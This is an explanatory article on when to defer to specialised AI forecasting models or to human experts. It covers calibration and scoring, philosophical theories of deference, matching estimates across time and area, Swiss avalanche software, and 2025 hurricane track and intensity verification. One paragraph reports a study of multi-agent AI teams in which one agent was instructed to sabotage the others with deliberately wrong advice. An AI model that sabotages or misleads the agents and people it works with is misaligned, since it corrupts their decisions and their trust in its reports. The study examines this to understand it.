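# Deferring to specialised AI forecasting systems or to domain experts when they disagree

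## What it means to defer to a forecast

Deferring to a forecast means adopting another source's estimate in place of one's own, either in all cases or in a defined class of them. Weather forecasters, hospital doctors and avalanche services now often have estimates from both an AI system and human specialists, so they regularly have to decide when to defer. In October 2026, physics-based weather models and an AI model from Google DeepMind predicted different tracks and strengths for Hurricane Isaias. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center kept the official forecast close to the AI model's.

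A specialised model is an AI or statistical system trained to forecast one kind of outcome, such as storm tracks or sepsis (the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection). DeepMind's hurricane model is one example. Human experts draw on training, local knowledge and often direct observation of the case. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, will also give a probability on request, though nobody built it for that forecast. Weather forecasters also use an older tool, the physics-based model, which solves equations for how the atmosphere behaves rather than learning patterns from past data.

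These sources estimate either a hazard or a risk. A hazard estimate is the probability that an event happens, such as a 5% chance that a river overflows its banks tonight. A risk estimate combines that probability with the harm that would follow, so the same 5% chance is a much larger risk beside a hospital with generators in its basement than beside an empty field.

### Measuring how good a forecast is

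A source is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often events happen. Under the definition used in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020), events with a forecast probability of 30% should happen 30% of the time. Discrimination is the separate ability to give higher estimates to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random case with the event has a higher estimate than a random case without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

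The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A lower score is better.

Suppose ten storms pass over a town and three of them flood an underpass. Before each storm, sources A, B and C each give a probability of flooding.

| Source | Estimates for the 3 storms that flooded it | Estimates for the 7 that did not | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
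|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% each | 30% each | Yes | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| B | 90% each | 60% each | No | 1.00 | 0.255 |
| C | 60% each | 60% for two, 0% for five | Yes | 0.86 | 0.120 |

Source A is perfectly calibrated and no use at all for telling one storm from another. A clerk who knew only that three storms in ten flood the underpass could have produced the same numbers. Source B ranks every flood above every dry night, but none of the seven storms that it put at 60% caused a flood, and its Brier score, (3 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.255, is worse than the clerk's. B's fault is the easier one to mend, though. Someone with enough past cases can relabel B's 60% as something near zero and its 90% as something near one, whereas no relabelling can help A, which has only one number to relabel. (Ten forecasts are far too few to establish calibration in real life. A forecaster who said 20%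 every time, and was right to, would still see three or more floods in about a third of such runs.)

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best score on average only by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but states *q* can expect a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term does not depend on *q*, so they get the lowest expected score by stating *p*, which makes the first term zero. AUROC does not have this property, since B could halve all its probabilities and still score a perfect 1.

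Roussos argues that the figures from a source known to be calibrated indicate the real chances, so a person who thinks that known chances should guide belief ought to adopt them. When people defer to experts whose calibration they have not established, they treat those experts as if they were calibrated, which Roussos defends as reasonable where the expert is the best stand-in available. But calibration cannot settle a conflict, as the table shows. A and C are both calibrated, yet for five of the ten storms A's figure is 30% and C's is 0%. C deserves the deference because, unlike A, it sorts the storms by risk.

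### Three policies

A doctor might put a patient's chance of sepsis at 10% and then see that a specialised model estimates 40%. She can replace her estimate with the model's. She can weigh the model's estimate along with everything else she knows, and will probably settle on a figure somewhere in between. Or she can follow the model except under conditions she has stated in advance, such as when it has been given a blood-pressure reading that is plainly wrong.

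In legal philosophy, Ward (2016) draws a similar distinction in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority* between strong deference, which means adopting the expert's degree of belief, and weak deference, which means treating the expert's view as evidence. Ward argues that only weak deference suits a court, or any other setting where reliance on experts can be publicly justified. Much official forecasting seems to be such a setting. For example, a mayor who orders an evacuation has to defend the decision afterwards. However, a published record comparing past forecasts with outcomes is itself a public justification, and courts seldom have such a record for their witnesses.

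*Deference done better* defines deferring to a source as preferring to make any decision with its opinions instead of one's own. This is a demanding standard because a source can be the better guide for one decision and the worse guide for another, as B is in the underpass example. Suppose that closing the road costs half as much as a flood, so closing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a flood is above 50% (the action threshold). A town that follows B closes the road ten times, at a cost equal to five floods, while a town that follows A never closes it and suffers three floods. If closing costs 70% of a flood, the town that follows B closes the road on exactly the right three occasions, at a cost equal to 2.1 floods, compared with three for the town that follows A. C does at least as well as A at every threshold, so someone whose own estimates looked like A's could defer to C whatever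 the decision.

*Accuracy, Deference, and Chance* reaches a related result by considering accuracy: a person trusts a source on a question if and only if they expect it to be more accurate than they are on that question. Trust in this sense is specific to the question, so a hurricane model can deserve it for wind speed without deserving it for how many people will refuse to leave their homes.

Deferring on one number therefore leaves other beliefs to bring into line with it. Roussos has a procedure for this. First fix the probability that the expert reports, then revise everything that depends on it by Jeffrey conditioning, a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey which keeps one's own conditional beliefs in place. Say an emergency manager adopts a forecast of 30% for a hurricane strike. Her own view is that the evacuation road has a 50% chance of flooding if the hurricane comes and 2%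 if it does not. Her new probability for a flooded road is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 16.4%. The hazard figure comes from the forecast, while the knowledge of the road stays hers. (The rule is sound only if the forecast has not also changed her mind about how the road would fare in a hurricane.)

### Knowing more and reasoning better

A source can deserve deference because it has more information or because it makes better use of the information it has. The philosopher Ned Hall called the first kind of source a database expert and the second an analyst expert in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), a paper about why objective chance should guide rational belief.

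*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) uses a weather forecaster to distinguish two kinds of deference. If I defer to the forecaster completely, I adopt her 60% probability of rain as my own. Elga calls an advisor treated this way an expert. In symbols, P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H), where *P* is my probabilities, *P′* is the advisor's, and *H* is any proposition about the weather. This assumes that she has all the information I have, and more. Now suppose that, like Elga's narrator, I have secretly been seeding the clouds, and that her probability of rain is 5%. It would be silly to copy the 5%, because she lacks the most important fact. I should instead adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding: P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X), where *X* is the extra information. Elga calls an advisor treated this way a guru.

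To find a human forecaster's P′(H | X), one can simply phone her and tell her *X*. A specialised model usually has no input for it. If the model takes only heart rate and laboratory values, the nurse's observation that the patient has just become confused cannot enter the calculation, and somebody has to guess how far it would have moved the answer. That guess is itself a human judgement, subject to human error. So a person may grant that a model is the better analyst and still have good reason to depart from its figure, provided that they actually have a relevant fact that the model lacks.

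Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right. We become confident of snow when we hear that a forecaster is, but if we hear that she is confident it will rain eggplants, we conclude that something has gone wrong with her. People also make mistakes when picking advisors, so even a perfect advisor does not warrant absolute trust.

Elga defends the equal weight view for ordinary disagreements. On this view, if I thought beforehand that the other party was as likely as I was to be right in a disagreement, learning that we disagree gives me no reason to favour my own answer. The argument is a reduction to absurdity. Suppose I were entitled to be 70% confident that I am right whenever such a peer and I disagree about who won a horse race. After a hundred disagreements, I should expect to have been right in about seventy and conclude that I am the better judge, without having checked a single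 result. A forecaster makes the same mistake if, after overruling a model a hundred times, they come to feel from the overruling alone that the model is poor.

Despite its name, the view does not call for equal shares everywhere. What counts is how likely one thought each party was to be right, setting aside one's own reasoning on the disputed question but allowing for the circumstances in which the disagreement arose. Elga's example is a friend who cannot think straight in hot weather. If I was already 80% confident that she would be the one in error in a hot-weather dispute, then 80% is what I should hold when one comes along. Another case, which Elga takes from the philosopher David Christensen, concerns a modest restaurant bill. I work out a share of $28, my friend gets $280, and I may reasonably favour my own answer, because an answer that strikes me as insane was always more likely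 to be the wrong one. (If she finds mine equally insane, and past disputes of that kind have gone each way about half the time, the advantage disappears.)

All of this assumes that the advisor has been rated. Elga declines to give a general method for doing so, because the right method depends heavily on the domain. For forecasts, the obvious method is to compare the advisor's past forecasts with the outcomes.

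### Should the source's estimate replace one's own reasons?

Linda Zagzebski made the boldest case for replacement in 2012, when she adapted the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of political authority to belief. She argues that an authority's belief gives a person a preemptive reason, which replaces their other reasons. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) sets out the view before criticising it. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light because the law requires it. She still knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but she does not weigh these things when she decides to stop. In the same way, someone who accepts an authority on a subject remains aware of their own evidence but does not use it in deciding what to believe. For Zagzebski, this is justified by the person's conscientious judgement that they are more likely to reach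 the truth by believing the authority than by working it out alone.

Raz supports this with an argument about error rates. Suppose a model and a forecaster disagree on twenty yes-or-no forecasts, and the model is right in fourteen of them and the forecaster in six. If she always adopts the model's answer, she gets fourteen right. If she gives the model extra weight but still keeps her own answer in half of the cases, she can expect to get seven right of the ten where she yields and three of the ten where she does not. Her expected total is then ten, four fewer than if she always deferred.

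Zagzebski also cites a psychological finding that when a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, people tend to guess green on about 75% of trials, while rats end up choosing green every time. The rats are right 75% of the time. If people's guesses are unrelated to the next colour, they are right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Raz's argument applies only when no other relevant information is available, and much of Lackey's criticism targets this condition. One problem is that an authority may say something outrageous. Zagzebski imagines a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and replies that the physician stops being an authority because we trust our belief that this is too many more than we trust the physician. Lackey objects that if we have set aside all our own evidence, we have no basis for finding the prescription outrageous. And if we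 may check each instruction for signs that the authority has lost its standing, we are weighing evidence after all. Lackey also argues that when an authority loses its standing, a person who has spent years not gathering or thinking about their own evidence has very little to fall back on. Forecasters who stopped analysing storms because a model did it better would be in that position if the model failed.

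Lackey has two relevant replies to the error-rate argument. One is that a person can always follow the authority without replacing their other evidence, because the authority's word could be strong enough to outweigh it every time. This is correct, but the error rate is the same either way. The reply also fits how forecasters talk. During a storm for which the official forecast closely matched one of the AI models, the hurricane centre's director, Michael Brennan, told KSL that such models were "another piece of evidence".

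The other reply is that some policies beat constant obedience, such as following the authority except when one is certain it is wrong, knows it is wrong, or finds what it says highly doubtful. Lackey holds that people who adopted any of these would do better than the rats. This is true by definition for the exception based on knowledge, because nobody can know a falsehood, but for certainty and doubt it depends on the person. In the twenty disagreements above, a forecaster who overrules the model in four cases gains only if she is right in more than two of them, and strong doubt does not guarantee that. Following with stated exceptions is the most promising of the three policies, but its value depends on whether the exceptions match the model's mistakes, which can only be checked against outcomes.

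Lackey's own proposal is to always treat experts as advisors, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with the rest. One attraction of this approach is that it can still be used when experts conflict, whereas replacement cannot. If a cardiologist and a model are both authorities, their estimates of 10% and 40% cannot both replace the doctor's own view. Roussos finds the same gap in the formal theory, which does not define deferring to two experts at once. If the doctor defers to them in turn, the last expert's estimate stands, so the result would depend on the order in which she opened her messages. Someone who holds several conflicting estimates has to compare the sources before deferring to any of them.

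### Whether a model can be an authority

Zagzebski's principle, as Lackey quotes it, concerns the authority of "another person's belief". A storm model is not a person, and it is at least doubtful that it has beliefs. Raz's arithmetic requires only two error rates, so it works just as well when one of them is a machine's.

The advisor model fits AI forecasting systems less well. Lackey expects an expert to be able to answer questions and challenges. She gives the example of an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely on the word of a competent colleague. Matilda has not seen the test results and could not explain them. Lackey grants that Matilda may know the diagnosis but still thinks she is in no position to assert it flatly. Most specialised models return a number without reasons, and a doctor or forecaster who passes that number on is in the same position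 as Matilda. A language model can produce reasons on request, which makes it look more like an advisor, but that appearance deserves some suspicion. Lackey suggests that when people cannot tell which expert is more reliable, they can still tell who explains things clearly and listens well. This may be sound advice for choosing a hospital ethicist, but forecasts can be scored for accuracy, and clarity is a poor substitute for that.

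Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to how AI systems treat each other. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) analyses conversations within teams of AI agents using Raz's and Zagzebski's contrast between testimony as evidence to integrate and authority to defer to. In one experiment, a team had to rank equipment for survival on the Moon, and one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the others. The team's performance barely fell, which the paper puts down to majority consensus filtering out the bad advice. The same process can also dilute the influence of the one member who has the right answer, which is the problem the title refers to.

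### When trained judgement is trustworthy

When a source has no adequate track record, one has to ask whether it could have become good at the task. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises two conditions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein gave in 2009 for reliable human intuition. The environment must be regular enough to learn, and the expert must have had long practice in it, with feedback prompt and clear enough to show which judgements were mistaken. An avalanche forecaster who sees the next morning which slopes slid is well placed to learn. Long-range political prediction is the standard example of poor conditions for learning, and Philip Tetlock found in 2005 that expertise tends to fail there.

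Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that medical diagnosis and intelligence analysis may both qualify. Diagnosis often does, but intelligence analysis seems more doubtful, because the truth can take years to come out and sometimes never does. They also cite many studies, beginning with Paul Meehl's in 1954, in which simple mechanical rules often outperformed clinicians' unstructured judgement. Experience in a regular environment therefore doesn't prove that a person will outperform a formula there.

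The condition of regularity applies fully to trained models. A model that learns from past cases can find only the patterns those cases contain, and if the event has no stable relation to anything in the data, more computing power will not create one. Even when such a relation exists, the training data must capture it. Brennan told KSL that some earlier AI weather models predicted hurricane tracks well but intensity badly, and that they had learned from large-scale data sets that were not specific to hurricanes.

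A model gets its feedback in training, from thousands of past cases with recorded outcomes, so it hardly matters how long each outcome took to arrive. A doctor will struggle to connect a decision with a heart attack nine years later, but a model can learn from the two together because both are in the data. Clear outcomes matter as much for models as for people, however. If the records list patients with undiagnosed sepsis as healthy, the model learns to miss them too.

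A human forecaster who is badly wrong one day may do something different the next. But if developers fix a model's parameters after training, the model will repeat its error for as long as the hospital or weather service uses it, unless someone with the authority to change or withdraw it compares its forecasts with what happened.

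## Checking that the estimates answer the same question

Some disagreements disappear once someone writes out in full what each source is forecasting. ClickOrlando's *Colorado State University issues 2026 Atlantic hurricane season forecast* (2026) lists three probabilities for Florida: 74% that a named storm comes within 50 miles of the state during the year, 43% that a hurricane does, and 21% that a major hurricane (Category 3 or stronger) does. Two people who had each seen a different one of these figures could argue about how dangerous the year looked, even though the figures are compatible because they describe different events.

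### What has to match

Two estimates are comparable if they concern the same event, severity threshold, area and time window. They should also be based on information from the same date and on the same assumption about whether anyone acts to prevent the harm.

The Florida figures differ only in the severity threshold. Differences in the event itself are easier to miss. A hurricane that passes 30 miles offshore counts in a forecast of storms within 50 miles, but not in a forecast of landfalls. (Hospitals have the same trouble with sepsis, which different models define differently.)

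The area that each forecast covers needs checking against a map. In its June forecast, Colorado State University (2026) gave an 11% chance of a major hurricane landfall on the US East Coast and a 14% chance on the Gulf Coast. Tampa faces the Gulf, but the university draws the boundary at Cedar Key, north of Tampa, so a major hurricane that struck Tampa would count towards the 11%. Avalanche forecasts also differ in scale. A public bulletin gives the highest danger expected in a region, whereas the Swiss models start from simulated slopes at individual weather stations (Techel, Purves and colleagues, 2025, *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?*).

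Time windows can differ even within one organisation. The US National Hurricane Center gives each area of disturbed weather one probability of becoming a tropical cyclone within 48 hours and another for seven days. If the chance were the same in every two-day period and independent of earlier periods, 10% in two days would amount to 31% in seven (1 − 0.9^3.5). Real disturbances don't develop so evenly, so finding a second seven-day forecast is safer than converting a two-day one. Some services have removed the mismatch themselves. In the 2024/25 season, Avalanche.report, a bulletin for part of the eastern Alps, moved to a 5 pm to 5 pm period and began coordinating its danger levels with neighbouring countries.

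A model's training data can also contain a time mismatch. Frank Techel, a forecaster and researcher at the Swiss avalanche institute SLF, described an example in *World of Science* (Hartl, 2025). When his team compared a model of spontaneous avalanches with radar detections, the model reacted slightly late. Techel thinks the delay arose because the model learned from human reports, which often come some time after the avalanche.

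Assumptions about protective action are the hardest to spot, because forecasts seldom state them. Suppose that 40% of patients with certain symptoms would deteriorate without antibiotics and 15% with them. A model trained at a hospital that treats such patients promptly will learn a figure close to 15%. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs the 40% figure, because that is the risk her patient faces if she withholds antibiotics. Something similar happens on ski slopes. Techel and colleagues found that avalanches triggered by people became more frequent, relative to a fixed sample of terrain, as the forecast danger rose, but dropped at level 4 of 5. They think this is probably because people stay off the slopes at that level. Natural avalanches, which don't depend on whether people are skiing, showed no such drop.

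### From grid cells to a region

Suppose a flood model divides a region into 20 grid cells and gives each a 2% chance of flooding tomorrow. A hydrologist puts the chance of a flood somewhere in the region at 33%. If the cells flood independently, the chance that none floods is 0.98^20, or 0.668, so the chance that at least one floods is 33%, which matches the hydrologist's estimate. In general, the chance of at least one event in *n* independent cells, each with probability *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

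However, floods in neighbouring cells are rarely independent, because the same rain falls on all of them. Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of crossing the region, each cell has a 20% chance of flooding if it does, and no cell floods otherwise. Each cell still has a 2% chance of flooding, but the chance that at least one of the 20 cells floods is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^20), or just under 10%.

| How the 20 cells are related | Chance that at least one floods | Average number flooded when any floods |
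|---|---|---|
| No two ever flood together | 40% | 1 |
| Independent | 33% | 1.2 |
| They share a storm, as above | 10% | 4 |
| All flood together or not at all | 2% | 20 |

On average 0.4 cells flood per day in every row, but positive dependence makes floods rarer and more widespread. That matters to someone deciding how many rescue boats to keep.

The top and bottom rows are limits, because the regional probability can't be lower than that of the cell most likely to flood or higher than the sum of all the cells' probabilities. A hydrologist who gave 50% would therefore disagree with the model whatever the dependence between cells, while one who gave 10% might not. If the model produces many simulations of tomorrow, one can estimate the regional probability without guessing the dependence, by counting the simulations in which at least one cell floods.

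The hurricane forecasts can be used to check this arithmetic. The April forecast gave a 15% chance of landfall on the East Coast and 20% on the Gulf Coast. If the two are treated as independent, they combine to 32%. CBS News' *First major 2026 Atlantic hurricane forecast predicts slightly below-average season* (2026) gives the same figure for the whole US coast. The June figures combine to 23.5%, and the university published 24%.

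### Information cut-offs

Colorado State University's forecast for the whole coast fell from 32% in April to 24% in June, 17% in July and 16% in August. *CSU Releases Final 2026 Atlantic Hurricane Season Update* (Cooper, 2026) gives the last two figures. In April, the university's researchers saw mixed signals in Atlantic sea temperatures, but by June, information through May pointed to a quieter season than average. A gap between a model's August figure and an expert's April figure would therefore mostly reflect the different dates.

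A few hours can make the same kind of difference with a live hurricane, so the National Hurricane Center classes its models as early or late, depending on whether forecasters could have used them in time. The centre issues its midday forecast at 15:00 UTC, starting from conditions at 12:00. The 12:00 run of the Global Forecast System (GFS), a physics-based model of the US National Weather Service, finishes at about 16:00, so the centre classes it as late.

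Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe how the centre makes an early version of a late model. For a 12:00 forecast, software takes the previous GFS run, from 06:00, smooths it and shifts it to match the storm's observed position and strength at 12:00. Hour 6 of the old run becomes hour 0 of the new forecast. The centre does this with runs up to 12 hours old, so a midnight run can be used for the 06:00 and 12:00 forecasts but not the 18:00 one. The shift corrects the storm's position and strength, but the surrounding weather is still what the model calculated from older observations.

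Comparisons with AI models need the same care. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists the mean of 50 runs of Google DeepMind's hurricane model under two codes, GDMN and GDMI. The centre uses GDMI when it compares early models. Someone who scored GDMN against the official forecast might credit the model with skill that came from information the forecasters did not yet have.

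This rule is for judging sources fairly and doesn't justify ignoring new information. An emergency manager who has both the 15:00 official forecast and the new GFS run at 16:30 should look at both. If they differ, the GFS run may be better only because it started from newer observations. In Hall's terms, it would be the better database without being the better analyst, and its advantage may disappear when the centre issues its next forecast.

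Aligning the times of two estimates does not remove every difference in the information behind them. Techel told Hartl that when large avalanches have already come down, the forecasters take this into account for the next day, but the Swiss danger-level model cannot, because it has no data on past avalanches. Like Elga's cloud-seeder, the forecasters have relevant information that the model lacks.

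### Turning a risk score into a probability

Many models return a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but isn't one. Techel and colleagues studied three Swiss avalanche models whose median outputs, across a broad sample of mountain terrain and winter days, were 0.04, 0.17 and 0.47. The 0.04 is an estimated probability that at least one sizeable dry-snow avalanche releases naturally on slopes of that kind. The 0.17 is the probability that the danger level is 3 or higher. The 0.47 is the share of decision trees in an instability model that classify the weakest snow layer as unstable, and the model's developers treat anything below 0.5 as stable. A reader who took 0.47 for the chance of an avalanche would wrongly expect avalanches on about half of the slopes on a typical winter day.

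Recalibration turns a score into a probability by looking up what happened to past cases with similar scores. Suppose a hospital finds 500 past patients whose sepsis score was between 0.7 and 0.8, and 60 of them developed sepsis. A score in that range then means a probability of about 12%, give or take three percentage points for chance. With fewer cases, it is common to fit a smooth curve to all the scores at once, such as

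log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × log(*s* / (1 − *s*)),

where *s* is the score, *p* is the probability, and past outcomes determine *a* and *b*. If *a* is −3.1 and *b* is 1, a score of 0.5 becomes 4%, 0.75 becomes 12% and 0.9 becomes 29%. A negative *a* lowers every estimate, and a *b* between 0 and 1 pulls extreme scores in towards the middle. As long as *b* is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so recalibration leaves the AUROC as it was. The hospital should test the curve on patients whose outcomes it did not use to fit it.

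Human forecasters' probabilities sometimes need the same adjustment. Cangialosi and colleagues report that in the Atlantic in 2025, cyclones formed more often than forecasters' seven-day probabilities of 10% to 30% implied. The 48-hour probabilities were generally well calibrated, with slight underestimates between 70% and 90%. If a well-calibrated model gives 25% for the coming week and the official outlook gives 20%, this bias may explain the whole gap. It is less clear how much to add to the official probability, because forecasters issue outlooks every six hours and many of the 664 in that year's record concerned the same few disturbances.

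Avalanche scores are harder to recalibrate because nobody records all the slopes that did not slide. Techel and colleagues therefore compared the models with the bulletin by matching ranks. In the data for the instability model, 36% of the bulletin's danger ratings were level 1, so they assigned the lowest 36% of the model's outputs, those up to 0.32, to the same class, and did the same for the higher levels. This gives both sources the same categories in the same proportions. It doesn't show that either is accurate, since random numbers could be sorted in the same way, so the researchers used records of real avalanches to check accuracy.

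### The Swiss SAFE system

The Swiss avalanche service has built most of these checks into the Snow Avalanche Forecast Editor (SAFE), the software it has used to write its bulletin since the winter of 2023/24. The bulletin rates danger from 1 to 5 across 149 small regions, with sub-levels such as 3-, 3= and 3+. Winkler, Trachsel and colleagues explain in *SAFE* that model output and forecasters' ratings can be combined only if they assess the same thing in the same format and resolution. A module called the virtual forecaster converts the model output to match the forecasters' ratings.

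It starts from the danger-level model, which estimates probabilities for levels 1 to 4 from weather data and simulated snow. The average of the levels, weighted by these probabilities, gives one continuous figure. With 10% on level 2, 70% on level 3 and 20% on level 4, for example, it is 3.1. (Level 5 is missing from the model, so on the very worst days its figure is bound to be too low.)

The bulletin describes conditions in the morning, so the virtual forecaster uses the model's output for 9:00 UTC, which is 10 am in Switzerland in winter. If danger is fairly high but will fall sharply overnight, it uses 21:00 UTC for the evening edition. The output covers 142 weather stations, each with simulated slopes facing north, east, south and west. The software interpolates between stations on a 1 km grid, allowing for elevation, then finds the median for each elevation band in each small region.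 It treats terrain above 2,600 m as if it were at that height, because the interpolation would otherwise give unrealistically high danger near the summits. It leaves out regions where the snow doesn't reach a depth of 50 cm anywhere.

After converting the continuous figures to levels and sub-levels, the virtual forecaster reduces them to what a human forecaster would enter: the highest danger in the region, the lowest elevation at which that level occurs, and the slope directions affected. Taking the highest value is essential, because a forecaster who enters 3 means that the danger reaches 3 somewhere in the region. An average over the region would make the model's ratings look too low every day.

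Meanwhile, each of the two or three forecasters on duty drafts a separate forecast for the whole country. SAFE counts 3- as 2.67, 3= as 3 and 3+ as 3.33, and averages all the drafts with equal weights. If the forecasters enter 3- and 3+ and the virtual forecaster's figure is 3+, the mean is 3.11. SAFE treats the danger as one level lower outside the elevations and slope directions named in a draft. It chooses the type of avalanche problem, such as new snow or drifting snow, by majority.

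Winkler and colleagues justify averaging on the grounds that the random errors in the forecasts partly cancel out. On their scale, the step from 2 to 3 counts the same as the step from 3 to 4, although the likelihood of avalanches rises more and more steeply. The average of the avalanche probabilities for a 2 and a 4 is therefore higher than the probability for a 3. This matters little when the drafts are close together, as they usually are.

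The forecasters can leave a draft out of the mean, such as when its author is still in training or when they think the model is wrong. Winkler and colleagues give the example of rain that has fallen as high as the weather stations. The danger-level model covers only dry-snow avalanches, so its estimate doesn't answer the forecasters' question on such a day. The forecasters then start their discussion from the mean and may depart from it where they can justify doing so.

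From November 2023 to April 2024, the virtual forecaster's rating was within one sub-level of the published bulletin in 88% of cases. Two human forecasters are that close to each other in 95% of cases. These percentages are not quite comparable, because the first compares a model with an agreed bulletin and the second compares two individual forecasts. An agreed forecast should contain less random error than an individual's, so the gap would probably be wider if the model were also compared with individual forecasts. The forecasters could also see the danger-level model's output while preparing the bulletin, which may have raised the 88%. Both percentages measure agreement rather than accuracy, and the model may have been right where it differed from the bulletin.

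The model's part in the work has grown in stages. In the winter of 2021/22, the forecasters consulted it only after agreeing on their own assessment, which they sometimes then revised (Ottmer, 2022). According to Sciena's *AI*, it first took part in the discussion in 2023/24, when the virtual forecaster was still a test version outside SAFE. SLF's *Resources* says it joined the standard procedure in the winter of 2024/25. While the model was only a second opinion, forecasters could mentally adjust for a mismatch of time or area. Its figure is now part of the calculation, so any error in the conversion affects the result.

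Techel told Hartl that by February 2025 the team was taking the median of the two forecasters' figures and the model's, whereas the earlier description of SAFE uses the mean. The choice affects how much influence the model has. If both forecasters enter 2= and the model gives 3+, the mean is 2.44 but the median is still 2. If the forecasters enter 3+ and 4- and the model gives 3+, the median is 3+, so the model determines the starting point and a forecaster who wants a 4 has to persuade the others.

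SLF still produces the bulletin in SAFE, with separate layers for dry avalanches, wet avalanches and a description of the snowpack (SLF, *How is the avalanche bulletin produced?*). Techel told Swissinfo that he still goes through the data and makes his own forecast before using the models to test it (*Swiss AI model ‘listens’ to the mountain to detect avalanches*).

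## Comparing the track records of model and experts

Once two estimates answer the same question, the next step is to compare the sources' past accuracy. A raw comparison of past scores can mislead, because one source may have had easier cases. A fairer comparison includes only the cases that both sources forecast. It measures both sources and a simple baseline against the same outcomes, using the Brier score for probabilities and the average error for quantities such as wind speed. It also splits the results by how far ahead the forecasts were made and how severe the event was, and estimates how much of the gap could be luck.

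### Same cases and a simple baseline

A same-case comparison, which hurricane forecasters call homogeneous verification, scores all sources on the same set of forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues report that in the eastern Pacific in 2025, the US National Hurricane Center's official five-day track forecasts missed by an average of 100.2 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 km) over 67 forecasts, and Google DeepMind's hurricane model missed by 87.3 over 49. The model had fewer forecasts partly because it was not available for the first five storms. On the 49 forecasts that both made, the official error was 111.9 nautical miles, so the model's advantage was 22%, compared with 13% when each source is averaged over all its own forecasts.

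The centre's baseline for tracks is CLIPER5, a statistical model that projects a storm's path from its current motion and the behaviour of past storms. It uses no information about the state of the atmosphere, so anything it gets right took no real forecasting. A skill score gives the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than the baseline's:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

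For two-day track forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025, the baseline error was 191.0 nautical miles, the official error was 49.2, and the error of DeepMind's model was 41.4. The official skill was therefore 100 × (191.0 − 49.2) / 191.0, or 74%, and the model's skill was 78%. Skill scores can make a gap look small when both forecasts are far better than the baseline. Here the scores differ by only four points, but the model's error was 16% smaller than the official one.

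A baseline also shows how hard the cases were. Official three-day forecasts of Atlantic wind speed were off by an average of 15.8 knots (a knot is 1.15 mph) in 2025, 45% more than in the previous five years. The baseline error increased more, from 19.2 to 31.6 knots, so official skill rose from 43% to 50%. Someone who looked only at the official errors would have concluded that the forecasters were getting worse.

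Some critics consider CLIPER5 a poor measure of forecast difficulty and would prefer the average of several models as a baseline. Cangialosi and colleagues report that an unpublished study by the centre found that CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in official one-day track errors between 1990 and 2009, but only 23% at five days. They consider CLIPER5 less useful for a single storm than for a season. The choice of baseline matters when comparing one year with another, but it can't change which of two sources is ahead on the same cases, because the formula divides both errors by the same number.

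The choice of error measure also matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks a storm has a 60% chance of peaking at 80 knots and a 40% chance of peaking at 140. If she forecasts 80, her expected error is 24 knots, and if she forecasts 140, it is 36. Average error therefore rewards her for saying 80, even though a town in the storm's path needs to know that 140 is possible. If the forecasts are probabilities, a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score avoids this problem.

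### The 2025 hurricane season

The table gives the average errors that Cangialosi and colleagues found in their same-case comparisons for 2025. Each pair lists the official forecast's error first, then that of DeepMind's model.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic track (nautical miles) | Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | Atlantic wind speed (knots) | Eastern Pacific wind speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
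| 12 | 20.4 / 19.6 | 18.0 / 18.3 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 5.4 / 6.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours. "Slightly" is an understatement, because the model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. Official errors at those lead times have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, and at that pace a further 16% reduction would take about two and a half years. In the eastern Pacific, the model and the official forecasts had nearly equal errors for the first day and a half.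 After that the model was more accurate, and its error at four days was 27% smaller.

The model had no such advantage for wind speed. In the Atlantic the results were close, with the model more accurate by less than a knot from 36 to 60 hours and the official forecast more accurate at 12 and 120 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every lead time. Based on this record, an emergency manager in western Mexico would have been wise to use the model for a storm's four-day position and the official forecast for its strength.

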